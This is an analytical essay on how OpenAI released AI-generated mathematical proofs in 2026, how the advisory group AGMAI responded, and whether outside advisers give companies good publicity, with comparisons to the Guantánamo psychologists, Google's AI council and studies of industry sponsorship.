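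AGMAI's request for a record of failures is a better answer to Bussmann. A company that releases many results at once should say how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. Suppose a company publishes 700 solutions. If it attempted 1,000 problems, its model can solve most of what it is given, and a doctoral student should think hard before starting on a similar question. If it attempted 50,000, the model fails more than 98 times in 100. The proofs would be the same in both cases, so readers couldn't work out the success rate from them. Readers don't usually need this information about a human author, because they read the paper to learn mathematics, not to find out what a product can do.

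Finally, AGMAI asked companies for money and access. The money would support work to understand the results, in proportion to their importance and complexity. Existing non-profit institutions with established ways of awarding funds would decide who received it, rather than the companies or AGMAI. According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, the group wanted the money to support activities such as grants and conferences, and it wanted fair access to the technology so that science would not divide into ranks. Capucci (2026), in a post on Mastodon, understood AGMAI to be saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to the best models than by solving problems themselves.

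### The release of 6 October

OpenAI released 722 papers on 6 October, by Palazzolo's count in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. In a short post explaining the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its public recommendations.

The papers went into a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing software, with rules for revising and citing them. OpenAI also included Lean proofs of many of the results and promised to add more. But OpenAI controls the repository, so it did not meet AGMAI's condition. The company more or less admitted this when it said it was still exploring "community-hosted alternatives" that would.

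OpenAI disclosed less about its methods than AGMAI had asked for. It published 10 summaries of the model's reasoning, about one for every 72 papers, whereas the group had wanted one for each result. It also gave statistics on how many problems it had attempted and estimates of the computing used. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. That unit is convenient for mathematicians who subscribe, but it also shows everyone else what a subscription might do for them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that, according to the company, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents at once.

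OpenAI was vaguer about the two jobs it was supposed to do before publishing. It said it was committed to "further improving" citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. This suggests that it knew the papers fell short, but not by how much, and specialists in many fields would need a long time to find out. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI, but did not say who would choose them.

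OpenAI directly answered AGMAI's opening request, without saying that it was doing so. It wrote that it was important to "continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics", because this would speed up the development of tools for scientists. It was also working to release the model that had produced the results.

OpenAI has a point here, because a company can hardly improve a model's mathematics without testing it, and AGMAI itself wanted mathematicians to have better access to strong models. But testing does not require famous open problems. A company could use questions whose answers it already knows, or ask mathematicians for unpublished ones. OpenAI might reply that these tests are too easy for a model that can settle hundreds of open questions. In that case, it could give outsiders access to the model before using it on the problems they are working on. The post discussed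 none of these alternatives.

### Experts chosen by OpenAI

Twenty days later OpenAI tried another method. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results, and the experts had advised a different way of releasing each one.

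The mathematical result was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a question about how little space is needed to turn a needle so that it points in every direction. Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in the year partly for proving the three-dimensional case. The computer science result was that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Most computer scientists had believed this hypothesis, which holds that for some problems no method is much faster than trying every possibility. The physics work concerned the theory of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together.

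IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews by The Verge, described how OpenAI handled each result. OpenAI published the Kakeya argument and left mathematicians to organise themselves to interpret it. For the exponential time hypothesis, it would set up outside research groups to interpret the result. It withheld the physics result for the time being and said that a team of outside experts would decide how to release it.

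Only the handling of the Kakeya result fits AGMAI's principles well. Mathematicians got the whole argument at once and could decide who would study it. For the exponential time hypothesis, OpenAI helped choose who would lead the work, which AGMAI had said companies should not do. The handling of the physics result fits the principles least, because a small group could see the result while everyone else had to wait.

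AGMAI objected almost immediately. By the morning of 27 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) was quoting a new statement from the group on Mastodon. AGMAI had "great respect" for the scientists OpenAI had approached, but believed that understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting until the Lean version was complete. The company now said that it was, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay. The quoted passage does not name the result, but the physics proof was the one OpenAI was holding back.

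Many of the researchers interviewed were just as annoyed. They expected that checking the results would take a lot of work, wanted the whole field to be able to join in, and asked why OpenAI was choosing experts to manage the process. Still, several called the results major breakthroughs, and Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, thought the Kakeya result looked well founded, though he had not yet checked the Lean proof.

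The disagreement exposes a weakness in Hairer's case for advising. He argued that mathematicians should answer when a company asks how to behave better, but OpenAI asked more than one group and got incompatible answers. AGMAI had recommended immediate release to everybody. According to OpenAI, its shepherds recommended something else for physics. The company could therefore follow one group's advice while ignoring the other's. That need not have been cynical, since physicists may reasonably want different arrangements from mathematicians. But a company that chooses both its advisers and which of their recommendations to follow can nearly always say that it listened to experts.

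### The committee on the Yang–Mills proof

The physics result included a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind modern particle physics. Physicists have calculated successfully with the quantum version of this theory for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI's model proved this for the pure theory, which describes the carriers of the strong force without the particles they act on. The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI did not solve the other half, known as the mass gap, which requires a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

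A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of engagement. The committee got to study a major result, and that access did not stop it from criticising the company in public. Its criticism is also more credible because the same people accepted the proof, so OpenAI cannot dismiss them as opponents who would have found fault with anything.

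However, the committee's criticism repeats Miller's from August almost exactly. Between the two, AGMAI had told OpenAI to search the literature and cite the papers where ideas first appeared. Either the company didn't try hard enough or its models still could not do this, as AGMAI had feared. If the models could not, someone who knew the subject could have checked the references before publication. Either way, the clearest and least controversial of AGMAI's recommendations had not prevented a serious lapse in one of the most prominent results of the year.

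Noticing this kind of mistake did not require privileged access either. Miller recognised his own argument in a manuscript that anyone could download. Specialists in quantum field theory could have found the problem in the Yang–Mills proof the same way if OpenAI had published it on 26 October. The committee's early access mattered largely because the company had kept everyone else out. A physicist who refused to work with OpenAI lost the chance to find the problem first, but would have been just as able to find it once the proof was public.

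### The recommendations compared with what OpenAI did

The table compares each recommendation with OpenAI's conduct in October and includes relevant later events. "Unknown" means that the public announcements are not enough to tell whether OpenAI's conduct matched the recommendation.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Said it was important to continue | Not followed |
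| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released 722 papers on 6 October and the Kakeya proof on 26 October, but held back the physics result | Partly followed |
| Send papers that a mathematician understands through the usual preprints, journals and talks | Did not say in its 6 October post whether any paper was of this kind | Unknown |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future; the Yang–Mills committee found poor credit | Not followed for Yang–Mills, unknown for most papers |
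| Write readable papers | Promised better exposition in future | Unknown |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives | Partly followed |
| Do not use results as marketing | Made no boasts about individual problems on 6 October, but measured computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro and mentioned the coming model | Partly followed |
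| For each result, disclose the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave 10 summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing | Partly followed |
| Explain how problems were chosen and how many attempts failed | Gave statistics on the number of problems attempted | Partly followed |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Provided Lean proofs of many results and promised more | Followed |
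| Fund human understanding, with independent institutions awarding the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and programmes, without saying who would choose them | Partly followed |
| Let mathematicians lead the work of understanding | Left the Kakeya proof to the field, but arranged expert groups for the other results | Partly followed |
| Give mathematicians fair access to powerful models | Offered 200,000 researchers free access in November | Partly followed |

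Some of these outcomes are matters of judgement. The entry on marketing could reasonably be harsher, since any company that announces 722 theorems from a model it plans to release is advertising that model. The offer of access, dated 16 November in OpenAI's news list *Science*, expands an existing programme and covers researchers worldwide, not only mathematicians. It promises "our frontier models", which might not include the models OpenAI keeps for itself, the ones AGMAI had complained about.

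Counting the rows would give a misleading score, because some recommendations were much harder for OpenAI to follow than others. It could easily provide Lean proofs, since its own models write them. Publishing some statistics takes almost no effort. To stop testing internal models on open problems, OpenAI would have had to give up its most impressive demonstrations while its competitors carried on. It followed only the easy recommendations, which is what one would expect if AGMAI had knowledge to offer but no leverage.

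The choice of repository is an exception. Moving the papers to an independent site should have taken fairly little effort, but OpenAI had still not done it by 6 October. A week may have been too short to find a site willing to take 722 papers that no human had vouched for. If the papers are still only on OpenAI's page a year later, lack of time will be a much less convincing excuse.

### Whether OpenAI ignored the advice

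In its reply to the first October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accused OpenAI of "ignoring the central premise of the Advisory Group's position" and said this showed total disregard for the norms of scientific research.

AHM was right that OpenAI had rejected AGMAI's opening request. OpenAI had more or less said so itself, and it soon acted accordingly. Its models found the proof that settled the Kakeya conjecture on 18 October, 19 days after AGMAI had asked companies to stop. Saying only that OpenAI had "drawn on" the group's recommendations leaves out that it had rejected the first one.

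The words "central premise" are harder to defend. AGMAI put the request first and stated it firmly, but it called the three that followed it "overarching principles", and all three assume that companies will produce results. It also said it had written the recommendations with companies' current practice in mind. "Total disregard" is also wrong if the Lean proofs, the statistics and the promise of money count for anything.

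AHM also objected to OpenAI's releasing more than 700 files at once. AGMAI did not raise this objection in its advice. It asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and it explained what they should provide "if many results are released at once". If OpenAI had published ten papers a month to give mathematicians time to absorb them, the last of them would have stayed secret for about six years. Researchers would meanwhile have been working on problems that the company had already solved. Once the results exist, AGMAI's preference for speed makes sense, even though so many papers at once are hard on the people who have to read them.

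A scientist can consistently ask a company to stop producing such results and, if it continues, to release them quickly. A doctor can likewise tell a patient to give up smoking and add that, if he won't, he should at least smoke outside. The second piece of advice does not mean that the doctor approves of smoking.

Advice of this kind is still risky for the adviser, because a company can follow the minor part and cite the adviser's help while ignoring the main recommendation. OpenAI did something like this in its post of 6 October. It credited AGMAI for help with the manner of the release, and a few paragraphs later it defended the testing. Everything it said about AGMAI may have been true, but it left out the most important fact, that the group had asked it to stop the testing.

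AGMAI had reduced this risk by putting its objection first and making it public before the release. AHM and Woit both quoted it, and Woit called it "a strong demand". If the group had offered only technical advice on citations and repositories, or had objected privately, critics could still have opposed the testing, but they could not have shown that OpenAI's own chosen advisers opposed it too.

### What else might explain the changes

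OpenAI did some of what AGMAI recommended, but that does not show that AGMAI caused it. Other people had been demanding better conduct for months, and the company had its own plans.

Several of the practices in the table are older than the group. OpenAI's August manuscript came with a Lean proof of every result, and the company had also disclosed roughly what the computing cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported in September that OpenAI had posted a paper, a Lean version and a public GitHub repository for that result. So the one recommendation OpenAI clearly followed, on formal proofs, was for something it was already doing. If anything, it did slightly less in October, when it had Lean proofs of many but not all results.

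Public criticism had already influenced the company too. After complaints in August about missing credit, it told Scientific American that it would make small updates to the paper that week. The Leiden Declaration had raised missing citations in June. Woit had asked for details of the methods three weeks before AGMAI did, and Yuen had asked for clearer writing in August. OpenAI could have compiled much of AGMAI's list from newspapers and a few blogs, without consulting anyone.

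The advisory group itself grew out of a protest. Hairer wrote that its "original impetus" was OpenAI's response to the Fields medallists' letter, which asked for no particular reform and set no terms. That complaint led the company to ask for advice, which weakens the claim that people who will not help have no influence. But the advisers told OpenAI where to deposit a paper and what to disclose about a failed attempt, which the letter had not done.

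OpenAI's internal plans are the hardest explanation to test. The company said on 21 September that the model's rapid progress had prompted its staff to discuss how best to inform mathematicians about it. Some version of the October release was probably under way before AGMAI finished its recommendations, since a week is a short time to prepare 722 papers. But the group may have influenced the release earlier, by telling OpenAI privately what it was likely to recommend.

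AGMAI most plausibly influenced OpenAI where it asked for something new and specific that OpenAI then did. The strongest example is the statistics on attempted problems. Woit had asked which agents and data the company used, what prompts it gave the agents and when, but he had not asked for a count of failures. A company also has little reason to volunteer that count, because it can only make its successes look less impressive. AGMAI may also have influenced the rules for revising and citing papers, since it had asked for a record of changes and a stable way to cite each result. These achievements are modest, but the count of attempts should help anyone trying to judge what the models can do.

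OpenAI's statement that it drew on the recommendations may well be true, but it is weaker evidence of AGMAI's influence than it seems. The company benefits from being seen to listen to respected mathematicians, so it would have had reason to say this even if AGMAI had changed very little.

OpenAI's drafts could provide better evidence. If a plan for the release written before 21 September already included the statistics, AGMAI did not cause OpenAI to publish them. If they first appeared after the group suggested them, it probably did. AGMAI could also provide some evidence by publishing a dated list of what it proposed and how the company responded, as far as confidentiality allows. Otherwise, outsiders cannot see what an adviser suggested in private, and its supporters and critics can only guess.

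Comparing OpenAI with other companies would help show whether its private conversations with AGMAI mattered. AGMAI addressed its recommendations to other companies as well, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances. One of Woit's readers complained that results from Anthropic's Claude had also appeared without prompts or transcripts. If Anthropic and Google start publishing their failed attempts without having consulted AGMAI, its public document or the general mood can explain the change without any private conversations. If only OpenAI does so, the conversations look more important. The comparison would be imperfect, since OpenAI had attracted most of the anger and had the most to gain from improving its reputation.

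What OpenAI does later may also help show whether advice or public pressure led it to act in October, a few weeks after more than 7,000 people had signed a letter against the industry's conduct. If it publishes full records of failed attempts in a year when nobody is angry with it, public pressure will be a poor explanation. If it quietly drops them once attention moves elsewhere, then it acted because of the protesters, even though the advisers had told it what to do.

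## How advisers can give a company good publicity

OpenAI's acknowledgement of AGMAI on 6 October was accurate, but it also helped the company's reputation, as the group's opponents had predicted. They feared that nine eminent mathematicians would give OpenAI cover, the good reputation a company gains from being seen with respected outsiders, whether or not it follows their advice.

### How cover works

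The fear rests on a sequence of events:

1. A company under criticism consults outsiders whom people respect.
2. It announces that it is consulting them.
3. People who cannot assess the company's conduct for themselves judge it by its associates.
4. The public, journalists and lawmakers put less pressure on it.
5. The company can then improve its conduct or leave it alone, as it prefers.

Advisers can give a company good publicity without anyone lying. An adviser's presence is informative only if she would have turned down a worse company. It is often sensible to assume she would, because a famous mathematician has a reputation to lose and would presumably avoid a company she thought dishonest. But Hairer thinks mathematicians should answer a company that asks how to do better even if it asks in bad faith, so his joining AGMAI is no evidence that OpenAI asked in good faith. Few people who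 see his name on the list will know that.

The company also gets the good publicity early, because it can announce its advisers before they have advised it on anything, and any embarrassment they cause comes later.

Several things can go wrong for the company. The outsiders may decline, or insist on terms that leave them free to criticise. Journalists may be suspicious of the announcement, and the public may distrust anyone who deals with the company or dislike the people it chose. The advisers may contradict the company in public. Even if the advisers reassure most people, the pressure on the company may come from others, such as its employees or specialists who can judge its work directly.

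### Two announcements on one day

OpenAI was under criticism when it approached the mathematicians. On 8 September Axios had written that the Navier–Stokes quarrel raised "a core trust question for AI-assisted science". Thirteen days later, OpenAI and AGMAI each announced the group.

The two texts agree on the main point, the group's independence. iXBT.com's *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's announcement, reports that OpenAI has agreed to let members give it unrequested advice, comment publicly on its effect on mathematics, publish their own conclusions and change the group's membership without its consent. These terms are generous, and a company that wanted advisers only for appearance would have had little reason to offer them.

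The announcement also said the mathematicians would not advise OpenAI on how to develop its internal mathematical models. That may have suited them, since nobody could then accuse them of improving the product. Eight days later, they still asked OpenAI to stop testing advanced problems on those models.

OpenAI's announcement opened with Navier–Stokes and its new model's other successes, which had come at a pace that "surprised the mathematicians within OpenAI", so people who came to read about the advisers read about the model's success first. In its own announcement, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence did not mention Navier–Stokes, and it described the other results as ones that OpenAI's staff "report have been produced by their internal model". By writing "report", the group avoided vouching for mathematics it had been asked only to help release.

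OpenAI was less careful about this distinction. The summary it wrote for search engines to show with its announcement says the group will "guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". To a mathematician, review means refereeing. AGMAI offered advice on "presentation and release" and did not mention review. According to iXBT.com, OpenAI also planned to ask members how significant new results were. A reader could easily conclude that nine leading mathematicians were checking the proofs, and at least one headline encouraged this. InternetUA's *Компанія OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026) said in Ukrainian that OpenAI had brought the group in to evaluate AI results.

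Accounts of how the group began vary too. AGMAI says that its first members decided on an independent group "in agreement with OpenAI". The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the mathematicians declined to join a board of OpenAI's own and organised independently. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, told the newspaper that they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI". Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have proposed a board and then accepted a counter-offer. But InternetUA, relaying The Verge, reported that some mathematicians found the process confusing, including one member of AGMAI.

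Wood gave that interview on the day of the announcement and used it to criticise what AI systems produce. She said it "often includes plagiarism", presents ideas unclearly, and usually comes without anyone willing to take responsibility for it. She was speaking of AI systems in general, but OpenAI was the only company the group was then advising. OpenAI had been able to use her name since that morning, and her criticism was in print by the next day.

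### How people reacted to the association

At least one blogger thought better of OpenAI before AGMAI had made any recommendations. Reece (2026) wrote on 21 September that the company had probably realised it rushed out the Navier–Stokes result, and that its new post "sounds like a good reset". One blogger is weak evidence, and he may have been reacting to the tone of the whole post rather than to the advisers. Still, this is how cover is supposed to work, with the company's reputation recovering before its conduct has changed.

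After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of using AGMAI for this purpose, describing it as the group "from whom OpenAI has claimed to derive its legitimacy". OpenAI made no such claim. It wrote that it had used the group's advice "to inform how we release these results", and it did not cite AGMAI to defend producing the results.

AHM's charge makes more sense as a prediction about what readers would conclude. In the second paragraph of a short post, OpenAI named the group, called it independent and linked it to the Institute for Advanced Study. Someone who read no further could reasonably have thought that the institute's experts approved of the whole enterprise. AHM would have been justified in accusing OpenAI of encouraging that impression.

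The press repeated the association but also undermined it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI "said it followed" the group's recommendations, which is stronger than what the company had written. It also reported that OpenAI had helped to assemble the group. But it immediately added that the company had not accepted every recommendation, and it quoted AGMAI's published request to stop testing, followed by OpenAI's defence of continuing.

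AGMAI's advice affected the coverage in another way. TechSpot's subheading gave the number of problems OpenAI had tried, about 4,000, which is the kind of figure AGMAI had asked for, so a reader who learned of 722 papers also learned that the model had been given thousands of problems. An adviser who gets a company to publish unflattering figures is doing something other than protecting it from criticism.

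Mathematicians did not become less critical of OpenAI. AHM's membership grew by a quarter between 8 and 21 October, just after the company had credited AGMAI. Mathematicians can read the papers and know the people involved, so they have little need to judge OpenAI by its advisers. Lawmakers and investors rely much more on who advises the company, but this coverage does not show what they thought of AGMAI.

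### Whether a refusal would have helped OpenAI more

Hairer joined partly because he thought that turning OpenAI down without trying to engage "would be the easiest way for them to get a PR win".

To get that win, OpenAI would have had to tell people that mathematicians had refused its request for help. Journalists would then have asked why, and would have learned about two months of complaints over missing credit. The company would also have insulted people whose praise it had used in May. It seems more likely that it would have said nothing and looked for other advisers. A refusal is news only once, whereas a company can mention its advisers every time it publishes something.

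Hairer has a stronger argument about who would have replaced the nine members. OpenAI easily found other experts in October, when it chose the "shepherds" for its largest results. If Hairer and his colleagues had declined, it could have gone to mathematicians who would not have begun their advice by asking it to stop. A refusal denies a company good publicity only if nobody else with a similar reputation is willing to provide it. In 2006, when one profession refused the American military in this way, the military turned to another.

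### Psychologists and psychiatrists at Guantánamo

In 2002 the US military began to use psychologists and psychiatrists to advise interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, its prison in Cuba, on how to question particular detainees. In November 2004 The New York Times reported that the Red Cross, in a confidential report, had described the treatment of prisoners there as "tantamount to torture" and accused medical staff of helping interrogators. The professional bodies for psychologists and psychiatrists then had to decide whether their members should work there at all.

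The American Psychological Association appointed a task force, which met over a weekend in June 2005 and reported in early July. The task force said that psychologists must never take part in torture and must report it if they saw it. But it also said that they could ethically advise on interrogations, where they would help keep the process "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". Defenders of this policy argued that interrogators under pressure drift into abuse by small steps, and that a trained observer can notice the drift and stop it.

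People make a version of this respectable argument whenever they join something they distrust in order to restrain it. But the military had already tried the safeguard. Its log of the interrogation of Mohammed al-Qahtani, which lasted from late 2002 into January 2003, records that a psychologist suggested putting him in a swivel chair to keep him awake, which contributed to the drift the psychologist was supposed to notice.

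Two medical bodies took the opposite view in 2006. In May the American Psychiatric Association declared that no psychiatrist should participate directly in interrogating a detainee, which included being in the room, suggesting questions and advising on techniques for a particular prisoner. In June the American Medical Association said that doctors must not conduct or directly participate in interrogations, or even monitor them with the intention of intervening. The ban on monitoring explicitly ruled out the safeguard argument. Both bodies still allowed members to give interrogators general training.

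The Pentagon responded within weeks. In June 2006 its head of health affairs, William Winkenwerder, told reporters that it would try to use only psychologists as consultants, citing the professions' different positions. The psychologists' policy thus gave the military the staff it needed and a respectable reason for using them.

The psychiatrists' policy kept most, but not all, psychiatrists out of this work. Jonathan Marks and Gregg Bloche reported in *The Ethics of Interrogation* (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine, that the Army was still training some psychiatrists for the role. The interrogations also continued, with psychologists taking part. The limits on what interrogators could do came mainly from the law. In December 2005 Congress restricted the military to the methods in the Army's manual, and in January 2009 President Obama applied the same restriction to the CIA.

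The psychologists' policy restrained the military very little. In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer the association had hired to examine its conduct, concluded that its officials, chiefly its ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had colluded with defence officials to produce guidelines no stricter than the military's own. He found that they mainly wanted to win favour with the Defense Department, but also wanted a good public-relations response to the criticism. Six of the task force's nine voting members had military or intelligence ties.

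Behnke and several others whom Hoffman named disputed his account and sued for defamation. Some military psychologists also argued that the Pentagon's rules already forbade abuse by 2005, so guidelines that matched those rules could not have been permissive. Even if they are right, the guidelines only added the association's good name to the existing rules.

In August 2015 the association's council voted by 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. That December, James Risen reported in The New York Times that the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees because of the new rule. Refusal succeeded here once the military had no comparable profession left to turn to. But the military gave up little, because most of the interrogations were long over by then. The association's rules also harmed detainees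 by keeping military psychologists from treating them, and in 2018 the council rejected a proposal to allow such treatment.

The case bears on the quarrel between the two groups of mathematicians, although torture is far graver than missing citations and AGMAI's members do not work for OpenAI. AHM is in roughly the same position as the psychiatrists in 2006. It can keep its own members away from OpenAI, but the company can find other mathematicians. AGMAI differs from the psychologists' task force in the way that matters most to whether advisers shield an organization from criticism. The task force approved of what the military was already doing, whereas AGMAI began by telling OpenAI that it did not endorse the company's practice.

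### Google's council and the Partnership on AI

AI companies had tried to work with respected outsiders well before 2026, and one attempt failed within ten days. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which planned to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met.

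Google had presumably hoped that a politically varied council would reassure people across the spectrum, but its employees judged the company by the people it associated with and thought worse of it. The employees also had leverage that outside critics lacked, because Google needed them to come to work. The council collapsed before it gave any advice, so its collapse doesn't show whether Google would have listened.

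The Partnership on AI lasted much longer. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set it up in 2016 to develop good practice in AI, and about a hundred organisations joined, many of them charities and universities. One member, the digital rights group Access Now, resigned in October 2020. It explained in a public letter that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought that governments should ban some uses of facial recognition, a position the partnership did not share.

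Access Now withdrew its name by resigning and told the public why. But the partnership had many other members and continued without it. One departure from a body of a hundred does much less damage than one from a body of nine. If Hairer or Witten left AGMAI in protest, every report of OpenAI's next release would probably mention it.

### Whether people discount experts with company ties

Advisers would bring a company little good publicity if people automatically trusted experts less for dealing with it. Experiments in medicine show that people do trust such experts less, at least when money is involved.

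Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They sent summaries of trials of imaginary drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. Each doctor read three summaries. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named the funder as a drug company, named it as the National Institutes of Health (a government agency), or didn't name a funder.

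The doctors trusted company-funded trials less. Compared with trials that named no funder, the odds of a higher rating for rigour were 37 per cent lower, and the odds of greater willingness to prescribe the drug were 32 per cent lower. Compared with government-funded trials, the odds of greater willingness to prescribe were about half. A highly rigorous trial roughly tripled the odds of greater willingness to prescribe compared with a moderately rigorous one, but company funding reduced credibility about equally at every level of rigour. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, objected in the same issue that readers should judge a trial by its methods and data.

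Members of the public react similarly. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships* (2017), John Besley and colleagues asked Americans about hypothetical research projects run by different combinations of organisations, such as a university, a government agency and a food company. People thought worse of a project when the company took part, even alongside more trusted partners. On this evidence, AGMAI's association with OpenAI might harm AGMAI's reputation more than it helps OpenAI's.

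People who know that an adviser is biased may still discount the advice too little. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess how much money was in a jar of coins they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. When the researchers paid advisers for the accuracy of the volunteers' guesses, the suggestions averaged about $16. When they secretly paid advisers for high guesses, the average rose to about $20, and when they told the volunteers about the payment, it rose to about $24. The volunteers discounted this advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so disclosure left them worse off.

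All three experiments concern a commercial interest, but AGMAI's members take no money from OpenAI, so an audience that distrusts paid experts might trust them almost completely. Working without pay protects the nine members' judgement, but it also makes their names more valuable to the company. This is presumably why OpenAI's announcements stress the group's independence.

A similar experiment could measure how much cover AGMAI gives OpenAI. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three versions of OpenAI's October announcement. The first would leave out the advisers, the second would say that the company had consulted them, and the third would add that they had asked it to stop testing problems on its internal models. Participants would then say how much they trusted OpenAI and whether they wanted lawmakers to regulate it. If trust rose with the second version and fell back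 with the third, AGMAI's public objection would be cancelling the cover its name provides, though only among people who hear about the objection.

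## What industry money does to professional bodies

AGMAI's members take no money from OpenAI, but many scientific bodies accept money from companies whose conduct they may have to judge. The money pays for conferences, prizes and breakfasts. Critics fear capture, in which a body's judgement drifts towards the interests of the company it deals with. Defenders usually answer that the sums are small, that sponsors give no orders, and that a body that cuts ties loses the chance to influence the company.

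### How money can bias a field of honest scientists

A company can change what scientists know by choosing which research to fund. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 per cent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10 per cent at highly processed food. Even if every project were accurate, readers would still get a lopsided idea of why people gain weight. The same article cites a 2006 overview of company-funded drug trials. Most compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug, so they couldn't show that a rival's drug worked better.

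In 2017 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used a computer model of a scientific field to show how far industry money can distort its conclusions. Each simulated scientist tests a drug by a slightly different method, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. A company funds the scientists whose methods already give favourable results. Those scientists publish more, and newcomers copy the most productive people. Eventually most of the field can come to believe in a harmful drug, although nobody has lied or changed their mind for money. Holman and Bruner had in mind the drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats. Studies that measured heartbeats made these drugs look good, but in 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that two of them were killing patients.

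People also tend to return favours, even small ones. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues compared American doctors' prescriptions with the payments drug companies reported making to them, most of which were meals costing less than $20. Doctors who had accepted one meal from the makers of nebivolol, a blood-pressure drug, had 70 per cent higher odds of prescribing it over similar drugs. Some of them may have accepted the meal because they already liked the drug.

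A sponsor that decides each year whether to renew its funding gives the recipient another reason to be tactful. Suppose a society relies on one company for a fifth of its conference budget, and a member proposes a statement criticising that company. The treasurer knows what losing the sponsor would cost, and the staff know whose jobs the money pays for. The committee may soften the statement a little even if the company never contacts anyone, and the minutes would show nothing improper.

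Selective publication can mislead people without any false statement. If a company runs 40 trials of a useless drug and judges them by the usual statistical threshold, about one will show a benefit by chance, and the company can publish only that trial. To guard against the same kind of selective reporting, AGMAI asked OpenAI to count the problems its models had failed to solve.

### What the sponsorship studies found

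The largest body of evidence concerns trials of drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

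Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results for a treatment's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. So if 60 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, which suggests that some authors described their findings more favourably than the data justified. Only four papers compared findings of harm, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

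The reviewers found that the sponsored trials did no worse than the others on the standard checks, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. A reader who checks a trial for the usual faults will therefore miss whatever gives sponsored trials more favourable results.

For tobacco the gap was much wider. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who later became senior author of the Cochrane review, examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They counted a reviewer as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the person had taken its money, made a submission on its behalf to the US Environmental Protection Agency, or taken part in at least two symposia it sponsored. Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After allowing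 for the articles' quality, topic, date and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of that conclusion were about 88 times as high for affiliated authors. That estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the bottom of the range is a large effect. The reviewers were assessing much the same published research, so differences in their experiments cannot explain why they disagreed.

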